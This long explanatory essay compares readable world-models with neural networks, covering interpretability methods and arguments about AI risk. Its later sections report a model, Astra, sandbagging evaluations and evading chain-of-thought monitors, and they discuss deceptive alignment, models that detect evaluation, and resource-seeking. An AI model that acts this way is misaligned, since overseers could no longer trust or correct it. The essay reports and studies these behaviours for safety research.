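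Ruthenis starts from how people understand complicated things. They divide a body into organs, organs into tissues and tissues into cells, and they can grasp each step because it is simple given the previous ones. He infers that the world itself has this layered structure. A description that uses the layers can include shared information once, at a higher level, instead of repeating it for every part, so the shortest complete description of a large and varied dataset should follow them. He therefore wants a process that compresses such data as far as possible and measures the length of the result in a language people can read, such as Python.

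An example shows why this might favour readable rules. Suppose a log records the floor and the robot's speed for each delivery, and we want to store whether the wheels slipped. We can store a rule and then list the deliveries it gets wrong. Picking out one delivery takes 14 bits if there are 10,000 of them and 24 bits if there are ten million. The sizes of the models and their error rates are invented:

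| Model | Size of model (bits) | Errors per 10,000 | Total bits, 10,000 deliveries | Total bits, 10 million deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | | 10,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Wheels slip on a wet floor | 200 | 100 | 1,600 | 2,400,200 |
| Wheels slip on a wet floor at high speed | 400 | 20 | 680 | 480,400 |
| Neural network with 1,000 weights | 16,000 | 5 | 16,070 | 136,000 |

With 10,000 deliveries, the rule about wet floors and speed gives the shortest description. The network makes fewer errors, but its weights take up more space than the reduction in errors saves. Ruthenis relies on this effect to keep opaque parts out. Compression might produce a strange new language that describes the world better than Python does, but the compressed model would have to include a definition of that language in Python, kept as short as possible. He expects the definition to be a chain of simple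 steps that a person could follow.

With ten million deliveries, however, the network has the lower total bit count, because its weights take up the same space as before while it avoids a thousand times as many errors. Counting bits therefore rules out a network only if some readable rule can do nearly as well. Ruthenis believes that such rules exist because the world has a layered structure, but the compression argument assumes this and can't establish it.

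### Three subproblems

Ruthenis divides the task into three subproblems:

- Learning abstractions. Given many measurements of the parts of something, such as the molecules of a cell, the process has to find the higher-level thing they make up. Ruthenis considers the theory of this well developed.
- Recognising a known abstraction in new data. The pixels that show parcel 7 now may show bare floor a second later, while the parcel appears in other pixels. The process therefore can't rely on a fixed link between pixels and parcels. Ruthenis says he understands this problem conceptually but hasn't formalised it.
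- Assembling the data. To learn what a parcel is, the process needs many examples of parcels, but to pick them out of raw data it already has to know what a parcel is. Ruthenis had only preliminary ideas about how to break this circle.

He thought a small group of researchers might solve all three in three to five years, perhaps followed by a larger engineering effort. That seems optimistic, because he had barely begun on the last subproblem and the other two depend on it.

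### The human example

Ruthenis's main evidence that a readable world-model is possible is that people have one. A person's mind can read its own knowledge of the world, and the brain acquires that knowledge with a reasonable amount of computation.

The human example isn't enough to support Ruthenis's argument, because people can explain how a warehouse works but not how they recognise a colleague's face. Ruthenis acknowledges in a footnote that parts of our knowledge may be accessible only to intuition, and replies that a model as understandable as our own would be good enough. But we can use knowledge we can't put into words because our brains can run it, whereas an outside reader would have only the words. Cyc's staff had working human world-models and still couldn't write enough of them down. Ruthenis could answer that his process would analyse the world directly rather than depend on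 what people can report about themselves, but then the human example would no longer show that the process can succeed.

### Whether it needs a revolution in program induction

Earlier attempts to learn symbolic models mostly failed. Ruthenis attributes this to the difficulty of searching through programs. A small change to a program usually makes it do something completely different, so a learner can't improve it by small steps as it can improve a network's weights. He therefore requires only that learning end with a symbolic model, not that it proceed through a series of them, so the plan may not need a revolution in program induction, the inference of programs from examples.

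WorldCoder and its successors already work somewhat like this, because a neural network searches for and writes readable code. Their results make the objection weaker than it would have been in 2020. But a game's rules fit into one program, and the network that writes the program has already learned about walls, keys and zombies from text written by people. Nobody has shown that the same method can extract the network's general knowledge of the world, which Ruthenis's model would have to contain.

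He also argues that making a model readable should add little to its length, because a program in any general-purpose language can run in any other through an interpreter of fixed length. Such interpreters do exist, but they don't make the programs they run any clearer. For example, a short Python program can run a neural network, and the network is still opaque.

### Whether the structure would survive

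Another objection is that a model of the whole world would lose the divisions that make small models readable. Courtis and colleagues found some evidence on this by having a language model write programs to model one game, using the same observations but different rules about program structure. Programs that had to keep each object type's behaviour in a separate part were the worst at predicting new situations. The successful programs listed the objects separately but worked out their interactions together.

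In the grid, for example, when the robot pushes a crate towards a wall, the result depends on all three, so the rule doesn't belong to any one of them. In a model of an economy, almost everything interacts in this way. However, the best programs in the experiment used separate parts where the evidence supported them, and they predicted better than programs written as one block. The experiment covered a single game, but it suggests that accurate models keep some readable structure, though not always the divisions a person would choose in advance.

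A model of the world would also be enormous, and labels alone don't make a model with billions of parts understandable. Ruthenis hopes that a reader could start anywhere, trace the definitions back to plain Python and then work forwards again. This would help with a specific question, such as what "cell" stands for in the model, but less with a question about the whole model, such as whether it contains anything dangerous, because the reader would have to check every part. Ruthenis himself worries that a model powerful enough to be useful, or the process that creates it, could be dangerous even without an agent attached.

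### Whether accurate learners become opaque

Cole Wyeth, who studies the theory behind AIXI, doubts that a learner can stay readable as it improves. In *Glass box learners want to be black box* (2025), he argues that a short, elegant program for intelligence probably exists but would become extremely complicated as it learned. He calls this intuitive speculation with some mathematical support.

The most relevant mathematical result is Shane Legg's theorem that a program able to learn every sequence up to some level of complexity must be about that complex itself. For any program that predicts the next bit of a sequence, we can construct a sequence that defeats it by running the predictor at each step and writing down the opposite of its prediction. The predictor is wrong every time, yet the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor, because a program that produces it needs only the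 predictor and a few extra lines. A predictor much simpler than the given level therefore fails on some sequence within that level.

Legg's theorem is a strong argument against the existence of a short program that predicts everything well without learning or storing a great deal. It is a weaker argument for opacity, because complexity here means the length of the shortest description. An encyclopedia is long and can't be shortened much without losing facts, but people can read it. The theorem also covers all sequences up to a given complexity, including ones constructed to make the predictor fail, whereas a world-model has to predict only one world.

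Wyeth's point about compression challenges Ruthenis more directly. A file compressed as far as possible looks like random noise, because any remaining pattern would allow further compression. Good explanations contain repetition, long names and examples, all of which compression removes. Ruthenis foresees some of this problem and compares it to code golf, in which programmers compete to write the shortest program and the resulting code is very hard to read. He thinks practical adjustments could prevent it, and they might if the process used compression to find the structure and then added bits to explain it. But the goal would then no longer be the shortest description, and someone would have to define what makes a description readable, which Ruthenis had hoped to avoid.

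Wyeth also cites Blum's speedup theorem, which says that for some problems, every program that solves them can be replaced by a much faster one. A commenter explained that in the usual proof, the faster programs contain stored answers that no general method could have worked out. These programs get faster by adding facts without the reasons behind them, which is roughly what Wyeth expects advanced learners to do. But mathematicians constructed those problems for the proof, and it is unclear whether ordinary prediction problems resemble them.

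Some readers of Wyeth's post thought a learner could keep much of its structure visible. One of them warned that even simple systems with visible rules can behave unpredictably, and that anyone who understood such a learner could also make it more powerful. Wyeth concluded that starting with a simple program may not improve safety at all once the program has rewritten itself into something that looks like noise.

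None of these arguments proves that an accurate model must be unreadable, but Rodionov's figures point to a practical reason developers might not use a readable one. With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, maintaining a tested program raised the score by less than three points and took more than three times as much computing. A developer who cares only about the score has little reason to use the extra computing, but someone who has to inspect the agent's beliefs might find it worthwhile.

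## Neural networks: what they achieve and how much of them can be read

In Rodionov's experiments, a better language model usually raised an agent's score more than a better way of storing knowledge did. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Rich Sutton argues that AI research has followed a similar pattern for 70 years. Researchers build their own understanding of a subject into a program, which helps at first. Then progress slows, and a more general method that can use more computing performs better.

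Many chess researchers had tried to encode what people understand about the game, and they were dismayed when Deep Blue used search to beat the world champion in 1997. About 20 years later, programs that combined search with learning from games against themselves succeeded at Go. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract.

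Sutton attributes this to computing getting steadily cheaper. If its price halves every two years, a fixed budget buys about a thousand times as much after 20 years. A learning program can use the extra computing to improve, but a hand-written rule about slippery floors gets no better. Sutton also thinks that the contents of minds are too complex to write down, so people should build only the methods that discover them. Cyc's history fits this view.

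Neural networks have achieved much more since 2019. In its *Safety overview* (3 September 2026), OpenAI rated its language model GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity. This means OpenAI judged that, with the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Also in 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol completed every public ARC-AGI-3 level with only notes in English. Networks have even become good at writing explicit representations, such as the millions of lines of formal proof about Signal's encryption.

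This record is strong evidence against writing a general world-model by hand. It is weaker evidence against explicit models as such, because Sutton's lesson is about who supplies the knowledge, not how it is written down. Search, one of the two methods he recommends, can be traced, and OPINE-World learned its Python rules from experience. A fair test would give a system that learns explicit programs as much data and computing power as the largest networks get, and none of Sutton's examples does this.

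### Whether the subject matter is to blame

The LessWrong post *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023) goes further than Sutton, pointing out that every generally intelligent system we know of, animal or machine, consists of a huge number of simple connected units, although researchers spent decades looking for something else. The post grants that this isn't proof. Evolution and network training both improve a system by small changes, which suits networks much better than programs. The results of such searches may therefore be weak evidence of what is possible, but they do suggest what people can expect to find soon.

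The post mainly argues that networks are hard to read because of what they learn. Human writing covers everything that exists and much that doesn't, so any model that predicted it as well as GPT-4 would be hard to understand, whatever its form. A system whose connected units fire at irregular times, as neurons do, would be even harder to follow. If an analogue device stored the connections physically, just reading one connection could be a major task.

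Size itself seems to make models hard to read, since people struggle with large models of every kind. But some forms are harder than others, because neural networks also store their knowledge in a way that makes it harder to read than its content requires.

### How researchers read a network

A network's weights stay fixed after training. Its activations are the numbers its units produce for a particular input, such as a camera image. *One Lens, Many Worlds* (Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) reduces the main interpretability methods to three operations: reading an activation, overwriting it and observing the effect.

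A probe reads a network's activations without changing them. Suppose the engineer wants to know whether the warehouse robot's vision network represents torn parcels. She shows it 1,000 pictures of parcels, half of them torn, records the activations in one layer, and fits a weighted sum of those activations that is high for torn parcels and low for intact ones. If the sum also works on new pictures, the layer contains information about tears, but the rest of the network may not use it.

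A feature dictionary is a way to look for concepts that nobody has thought to probe for. It is necessary because most units respond to a jumble of unrelated things. Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), explains that networks represent more concepts than they have units by giving each concept a combination of units, which researchers call superposition. The smallest example has two units and three concepts:

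| Picture shows | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Torn parcel | 1 | 0 |
| Forklift | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Wet floor | −0.5 | −0.87 |

If unit 1 has the value −0.5, the picture may show either a forklift or a wet floor, so the unit has no meaning by itself. A program called a sparse autoencoder tries to recover the three rows. It learns a list of directions dᵢ and describes each activation x as a sum of them, with amounts fᵢ that are zero or more, so as to minimise

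‖x − Σ(i) fᵢdᵢ‖² + λ × Σ(i) fᵢ

The first term measures the description's error, and the second penalises using many directions. For the forklift picture, an amount of 1 for "forklift" reproduces the activation exactly. Amounts of 1.5 for "forklift" and 0.5 for each of the others also do so, because equal amounts of all three cancel out. The penalty is λ for the first description and 2.5λ for the second, so the program selects the first.

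Someone still has to name each direction, usually by looking at the inputs that strongly activate it, and developers now use AI for much of this work. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in its model Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for hedging or hesitating. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts. If so, these features cover about 3% of them.

An intervention overwrites an activation to find out whether the network uses it. In activation patching, the researcher runs the network on two inputs and copies one activation from the first run into the second. Challagundla and colleagues measure the effect with

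recovery = (m_patched − m_second) / (m_first − m_second)

where m is some output, such as the robot's score for braking. Suppose this score is 0.9 when a worker is in view and 0.1 when the aisle is empty. If copying one layer's activation into the empty-aisle run raises the score to 0.7, the recovery is (0.7 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.75. That activation carries most of what makes the robot brake.

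Researchers can also increase a feature's activation directly. When Anthropic did this with the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model started to mention the bridge in unrelated conversations. This is better evidence that the feature is named correctly than a probe could provide.

### Changing a spider into an ant

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced a concept through a language model in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", which the model completes with "8". Answering seems to require the concept of a spider, although the word "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer.

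They looked for the idea with a method they call the Jacobian lens. A language model passes a long list of numbers, h, from each layer to the next. For every layer, they measured how a small change in h would alter the final layer's numbers, at that point in the text and later. They averaged the result over 1,000 texts to get a table of numbers J. Leaving out a normalising step, the lens reads an activation as

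word scores = W × J × h

where W is the table the model itself uses to turn its final layer into scores for possible next words. A high score means that the activation tends, across many contexts, to make the model say that word at some point. In the middle layers, "spider" had a high score.

The lens also gives each word a direction v in the space of activations, so the researchers could change the idea. They calculated how much of the "spider" and "ant" directions h contained and exchanged the two amounts. If the amounts were 6 and 1, for example, the new activation would be

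h′ = h + 5 × (v_ant − v_spider)

They made this swap at every position in the text and left everything else in h unchanged. The model then answered "6".

The model seems to have used the animal to work out the number. Across a set of similar questions, swapping the unspoken step took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by about 17% of the network's depth. If the direction for "ant" had simply contained a little of the answer "6", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth. With 50 such questions and replacements chosen at random from the same category, swapping the unspoken step produced the answer that matched the replacement in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

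A direction is most useful for reading a model if it means the same thing everywhere. Replacing the "France" direction with the "China" direction changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent in the expected way. Swaps like this worked in only 76 of 192 trials across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, or 101 at double strength. They failed mostly where the lens had hardly detected the original concept. Outside Anthropic, Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, which is a modest check on the method.

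### What the lens misses

The part of an activation that the lens can describe, which Anthropic calls the J-space, accounts for at most 10% of the variation in activations. The lens gives mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and its basic form misses concepts that don't correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary.

The readable part contributes more to the reasoning than its size suggests. Gurnee and colleagues also used a separate probe to find the unspoken steps in 90 questions, and divided each result into the part the lens could read and the rest. Swapping the readable part changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the rest, which was several times larger, changed it in 28%, and in 6% when they held the readable part fixed. In its summary of the work, Anthropic reports that Claude could still hold a normal conversation without its J-space but lost its more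 advanced thinking.

A readout can also be correct but irrelevant to the model's task. When the model read a Spanish passage, the lens showed "Spanish" whatever the task was. After the researchers swapped in "French", the model named French as the passage's language and chose Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, so it was not relying on the word for that task.

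A model can also use information that the lens doesn't show. When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right places, which requires some measure of their length. Yet the lens showed numbers only when someone asked how long a line was. So an inspector who sees nothing about an off-switch in the readout can't conclude that the switch plays no part in the robot's behaviour.

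Researchers have also traced circuits, which show how features act on one another. In an example Amodei describes, a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Its "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which combines with a "capital" feature to activate an "Austin" feature. By 2025 Anthropic had found only a small number of circuits, mostly by hand, and Amodei expected a model to contain millions.

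These tools can already help with audits. In one exercise, a team at Anthropic deliberately gave a model a fault, and several other teams identified it, some of them using interpretability. The Jacobian lens showed the words "secretly" and "trick" in a model trained to write malicious code. In other tests it showed "fake" and "fictional" when a model seemed to recognise that it was being evaluated. Such readings could help people check whether a model behaves well only while it is being watched. However, researchers had introduced the faults in the faulty models themselves.

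### Whether networks learn how the world works

Finding individual concepts in a network isn't enough to determine whether it has a world-model. That depends partly on how "world-model" is defined, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use the term for everything from video generators to learned simulators.

The best-known early evidence came from Othello, a board game in which players turn over each other's pieces. In 2022 Li and colleagues trained a network, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves without showing it the board. Probes could still recover the position of the pieces from its activations. When the researchers edited the activations as if a piece had changed colour, the network's predicted moves changed to suit the new position.

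In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained several types of network on Othello, and each network's preferred move was legal about 90% of the time. To test how much of the board the networks had learned, they then gave them small new tasks that depended on it. The networks often treated two different boards alike if both allowed the same next moves. A network trained further to report the whole board often got squares wrong, yet the board it reported still allowed the correct set of moves, so it had learned enough of the board to play legally.

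In their other experiment, a network with 109 million weights learned to predict orbits from ten million simulated solar systems. On new systems its R², a measure of fit that is 1 for perfect predictions, was above 0.9999. Vafa and colleagues then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. The network predicted the forces poorly. When a program searched for formulas that fitted its predictions, it found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The same program found Newton's law every time when it was applied to a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

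So a network can predict almost perfectly without representing the causes of what it predicts. Before Newton, Kepler's ellipses likewise predicted the motion of real planets without representing gravity. An agent that relies on such a network may predict wrongly when its own actions create unfamiliar situations, for example if it tried to move a planet.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to details of the design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own random starting numbers, so nothing in the design indicated that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. A probe for position in the trained network reached an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. The network could hardly represent a law about distance when it represented distances so inaccurately.

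Liu and colleagues gave the network plain coordinates instead of bins and added noise to its training data so that small errors would not build up. It then predicted orbits by fitting ellipses. When they also limited how far back it could look, it represented forces. This makes sense because, over a short time Δt, Newton's laws give roughly

next position = current position + last step + acceleration × Δt²

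and the last step depends only on the two most recent positions. With a longer record available, fitting an ellipse works just as well.

The same kind of network can therefore learn the right model or the wrong one, and we can't always tell which from its accuracy on the original task. Liu and colleagues chose the short record because they knew that the laws of motion work that way. This qualifies Sutton's lesson a little, although the hint was much smaller than the law of gravity itself. Nobody knows which hints to give for a world-model of everything, or has the correct answer to compare with the result.

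### A theorem about capable agents

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that some agents must have learned to predict the world. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, the agent always knows which one it is in, and it can get from any state to any other.
- The agent has at least two actions, and the probabilities of their results don't change over time.
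- The agent's choices are not random. For every goal that requires up to n steps in sequence, or a choice between such sequences, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

An outsider can then work out the probability P of any result of any action from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The method is to offer the agent pairs of goals. Suppose the warehouse robot can choose between slipping at most 15 times in 100 trips down the wet aisle and slipping more often than that. If it chooses the second, it must be acting as if a slip is fairly likely. If it switches to the first when the limit rises to 25, the chance of a slip is probably between 15% and 25%. For a true probability of 0.2 and a δ of 0.1, the error is at most 0.06 when n is 101 and 0.006 when n is 10,001. Agents that can carry out longer plans must therefore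 have better models.

In a test with 20 states and five actions, the method recovered the probabilities well on average, even though the agent violated the third assumption by failing completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to environments the agent can't fully observe and to less general agents.

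The result is compatible with the failure of the orbit network, which predicts one kind of sequence and pursues no goals. It also applies only to agents that plan, because Richens and colleagues prove that an agent whose goals all concern the next step reveals nothing about these probabilities. The theorem shows that a planning agent's choices contain the information, but they do not claim that the agent uses the model to plan.

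Richens and colleagues suggest that extracted models could help with safety, for instance by providing the world-model that Dalrymple and colleagues need to verify plans. With the numbers above, however, the estimate for a collision whose true probability is 0.001 could be off by almost 0.005, so the model might be least reliable about the rare accidents that matter most. An inspector also needs a list of states before she can ask about them. Twenty states and five actions give 2,000 probabilities, but a warehouse described by 1,000 yes-or-no facts has 2^1000 states. The theorem assumes the ontology is given, and finding one was already the hard part of reading a network.

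### Written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer, and developers use other AI models to monitor this text, known as a chain of thought. It is the closest thing a large network has to the warehouse robot's readable store, but it is incomplete because models can also reason without writing down the steps. When Gurnee and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers, before the model had written anything.

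Gizmodo notes that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues co-wrote a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile". In September 2026 OpenAI reported that the monitoring had become less effective. Compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly in an evaluation without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes evaded them during sabotage tasks. The model card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports significantly lower monitorability for most output lengths.

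These findings come largely from tests in which people told Astra to hide something. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text, and took this to mean that evasion may be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. Some of that difference could come from misbehaviour that the monitors missed, since Astra is better at evading them, but OpenAI's tests of behaviour also found Astra better at respecting limits.

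Future model designs may make the problem worse. According to Fortune (2026), Astra uses looped transformers, which send activations through the same layers repeatedly, so they can do more computation between written words. Several safety experts worried less about Astra than about rivals who might copy the technique and extend it until no readable steps were left. OpenAI concluded that developers need ways to audit a model besides reading its chain of thought. The Jacobian lens is one candidate, but so far researchers can use it to read only words and short phrases, not arguments.

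### Access and understanding

A network is still easier to inspect than any brain in one respect, because researchers can copy it, run it on the same input as often as they like, and read or change every number in it. *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* cites a maze-solving network that researchers could steer towards various goals by changing a single activation, and argues that understanding a network should make this kind of control possible.

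The usual reply is that having access to a network does not mean understanding it, and the number of possible tests supports this. If changing one weight and observing the result takes a second, testing each of the orbit network's 109 million weights takes about three and a half years, and testing every pair takes about 190 million years. The engineer could also control her robot without understanding it, since she could find a setting that makes it brake without learning what else that setting does.

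The orbit network is a good test of both positions because outsiders had all its weights. Its predictions looked excellent, and Liu and colleagues found the distorted map of space only by looking inside. But they knew what to look for, because they knew Newton's law and its dependence on distance, and they could compare the network's map with the true one. The Python model of a crate puzzle is easier to inspect, because a reader can get an idea of what to check from a line about red crates, whereas someone reading a table of weights must already have a hypothesis.

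For this reason, current methods are much better at confirming that a network uses a particular idea than at ruling one out. If the engineer finds a feature for her robot's off-switch, and changing that feature alters the robot's plans as she would expect from its label, she has good evidence that the robot takes the switch into account. But if she finds no such feature, the robot may still represent the switch in the larger part of its activations, which she can't read with her tools.

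In 2025 Amodei set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most problems in its models by 2027, and said he would bet strongly that a thorough "MRI for AI" would exist within five to ten years. He also feared that AI would advance so quickly that this would be too late. The Jacobian lens is progress towards his goal, but it captures at most a tenth of the variation in a model's activations, so it can't yet be used to certify that a model is safe.

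## Whether the risk arguments depend on the architecture

In the Sorcerer's Apprentice example, the broom that floods the workshop is dangerous because it ranks its actions by a utility function that Mickey wrote. Nobody writes a utility function for a large neural network, and researchers can't yet reliably read a network's goals from its weights. If the classic argument for AI risk depends on a hand-written utility function, it implies little about the systems that companies now build.

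### The argument, premise by premise

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace of the research project AI Impacts sets out the argument to look for gaps in it. In her version, superhuman AI systems will probably be goal-directed, their goals will probably be disastrous for people, and such systems could take control of the future. The table divides these claims further and lists what each one requires.

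| Premise | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 1. People will build AI systems that plan much better than people do. | Neither a utility function nor goals |
| 2. Some of these systems will pursue goals over long periods. | Competent pursuit of goals |
| 3. The builders will write down a goal that leaves out things people care about. | An explicit utility function |
| 4. Most goals give such a system reasons to gain resources and to stay switched on. | Competent pursuit of goals |
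| 5. The system will try to keep its goals as they are. | Competent pursuit of goals |
| 6. People won't be able to stop the system. | Neither, since this depends on the system's abilities and access |

Only premise 3 requires an explicit utility function. The argument can therefore still hold for a different architecture if something replaces premise 3 and there are good reasons to believe premise 2.

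Premise 4 may need even less than the table suggests. A participant in a debate about goal-directed AI imagined a chess program whose search uses up a computer's memory. The operating system shuts down other programs to free memory, which lets the chess program search further and play better. Training then reinforces the style of search that caused this. The chess program would have learned to cause these shutdowns without representing the other programs at all.

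### Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem

Writers on AI risk have often supported premise 2 with von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem about consistent preferences. The theorem concerns choices between lotteries, which give each outcome some probability. A ≻ B means that the agent prefers A to B, and pA + (1 − p)C is a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. The theorem has four axioms:

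- Completeness. For any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity. If A ≻ B and B ≻ C, then A ≻ C. The same holds for indifference.
- Continuity. If A ≻ B ≻ C, there is some p at which the agent is indifferent between B and pA + (1 − p)C.
- Independence. If A ≻ B, then pA + (1 − p)C ≻ pB + (1 − p)C, for any C and any p above zero.

An agent satisfies all four axioms exactly when, for some utility function U, it prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility. Continuity also gives a way to find U. The warehouse robot valued an early delivery at 10, a delivery one minute later at 8 and a broken parcel at −50. It is therefore indifferent between the later delivery and a lottery with a 29/30 chance of an early delivery and a 1/30 chance of a broken parcel, since 29/30 × 10 + 1/30 × (−50) = 8. An observer who discovered this indifference could work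 out the relative sizes of the utilities without looking inside the robot.

The usual argument for transitivity is the money pump. Suppose a purchasing program prefers oranges to pears, apples to oranges, and pears to apples, and will pay a penny for each swap to a fruit it prefers. It starts with a crate of pears and £1. A trader sells it oranges for its pears and a penny, then apples for the oranges and a penny, then the original pears for the apples and a penny. The program now has its pears back and 97p, and after 33 rounds it has the same pears and one penny.

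But an agent can avoid such losses without satisfying every axiom. John Wentworth has described agents made of several subagents. Suppose one part of the robot ranks routes by speed and another by safety, and the robot changes its route only if neither part ranks the new one lower. Given a fast, risky route and a slow, safe one, it keeps whichever it already has. It isn't indifferent between them, because a one-penny bonus wouldn't make it switch in either direction. Its preferences are incomplete, so no single utility function represents them. Yet nobody can drain its money through repeated trades, because it never accepts a series of trades that leaves either part worse off.

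### Whether consistency implies goals

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 that the theorem can't support premise 2 because any behaviour maximises some utility function. Let h be a complete history of an agent's actions and observations, and define

U(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one the agent would in fact take, and 0 otherwise

Whatever an agent does earns the highest possible score under a utility function that values exactly that behaviour. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* illustrates this with a creature that just twitches. The creature maximises a utility function that values exactly those twitches, but this gives it no interest in resources or in staying alive.

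The same construction applies to the purchasing program. The program has wasted 99p if its utility depends only on the fruit and money it ends up with. But if its utility can depend on the whole history, it may assign utility to trading in circles, and the axioms don't exclude this.

Shah also asked what the theorem would imply in a world without chance, where an AI could predict everything. There it amounts to little more than transitivity, which means that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Nobody could derive a catastrophe from that, yet an AI that could predict everything should be no less dangerous.

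One response, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts Shah's argument as technically sound but claims that it misses an important connection between consistency and goals. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, replied that the mathematics was never meant to prove that agents have goals. She reads Yudkowsky as claiming that if we assume an agent is goal-directed, expected utility maximisation is the correct model of it. She agreed with Shah that the model excludes nothing unless we restrict the utility function further. Shah thinks that people are likely to build goal-directed agents, but he does not base this on the theorem.

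The two therefore disagree little about the mathematics, and support for premise 2 has to come from facts about how people build AI. Reinforcement learning provides some support. If developers reward an agent for results, such as writing a program that passes its tests, an agent that wanders in circles gets a low score and training changes it. This is a good reason to expect agents trained this way to act as if they valued outcomes. The reason is weaker for a network that has only learned to predict text, and it doesn't determine how far into the future the outcomes lie.

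Shah and Kosoy do disagree about whether a powerful planner needs goals. Shah's example was Google Maps, which finds good routes without trying to gain power. Kosoy answered that Google Maps works only within the map it is given, whereas a general AI has to build its own model of the world, and any sufficiently good model will include the fact that resources are useful. She also thought that having a person carry out the plan makes little difference, because a person who can't understand the plan is in effect an extension of the machine, and one who can might as well let the machine carry it out. Her first point shows that the machine's model would represent resources as useful, but not that the machine would try to obtain them. Her second point is convincing for long, complicated plans.

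### Systems that are only partly coherent

Grace accepts that a true utility maximiser would be dangerous with most goals. But exact maximisation takes too much computation, so she expects every real system to be what she calls a pseudo-agent, which pushes towards some goal without consistently maximising anything. Pseudo-agents range from a thermostat to a machine that builds a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit.

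A useful system might be closer to a thermostat than to an expected utility maximiser. Grace imagines a household robot that runs on a huge number of reflexes, such as "if body is in hallway, move North". Together they could keep a house tidy, but the robot wouldn't look for new ways to tidy it, and none of its reflexes would lead it to make itself more coherent. Customers may even prefer a less thorough system like this if maximisers cause unwelcome side effects whenever their owners specify a goal badly. Grace notes that employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

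Omohundro expected advanced systems to remove their own inconsistencies. Grace doubts that every attempt would succeed. In her example, an agent prefers apples to bananas, is indifferent between bananas and oranges, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices a conflict about oranges and pears and decides to value them equally. Now it prefers apples to bananas, bananas to oranges, and pears to apples, so it still has a cycle. She suspects such failures are less common than improvements, but her broader point is that the pressure towards coherence has finite strength, and that nobody knows how coherent a system must be to cause a disaster.

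This is a serious gap in any argument that goes straight from "the system has a goal" to "the system will do whatever best serves that goal". It doesn't guarantee safety, because a system can be inconsistent in many ways and still cause great harm in pursuit of one thing. People are pseudo-agents too, and Grace considers them close enough to maximisers to be alarming.

### Goals that nobody wrote

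*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Evan Hubinger and colleagues, 2019) offers a replacement for premise 3. Training selects a network that scores well on the developers' objective. If the network itself searches for actions that serve some goal, that goal may differ from the developers' objective. For example, suppose the warehouse robot earns a reward for each parcel it brings to the dock, and in training the dock is always under a yellow lamp. A robot that tries to bring parcels to the dock and one that tries to bring them to a yellow lamp earn the same reward in training, and their behaviour differs only when someone hangs a yellow lamp elsewhere.

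Hubinger and colleagues also described a worse possibility, which they called deceptive alignment. A network with a different goal might understand that it is in training and behave as its developers want so that they don't change it. More training on the same objective wouldn't reveal the difference, because the network would score well as long as it expected further training.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) base much of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on this version of the argument. They describe modern AI as grown rather than crafted, and argue that developers don't get what they train for. In one of their analogies, natural selection favoured ancestors who found energy-rich food, which left humans with a taste for sweetness that they now satisfy with sweeteners containing almost no energy. The revised premise 3 is that training will give some systems goals that differ enough from the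 intended ones to matter. This premise doesn't require a system to have a written utility function or a readable model of the world.

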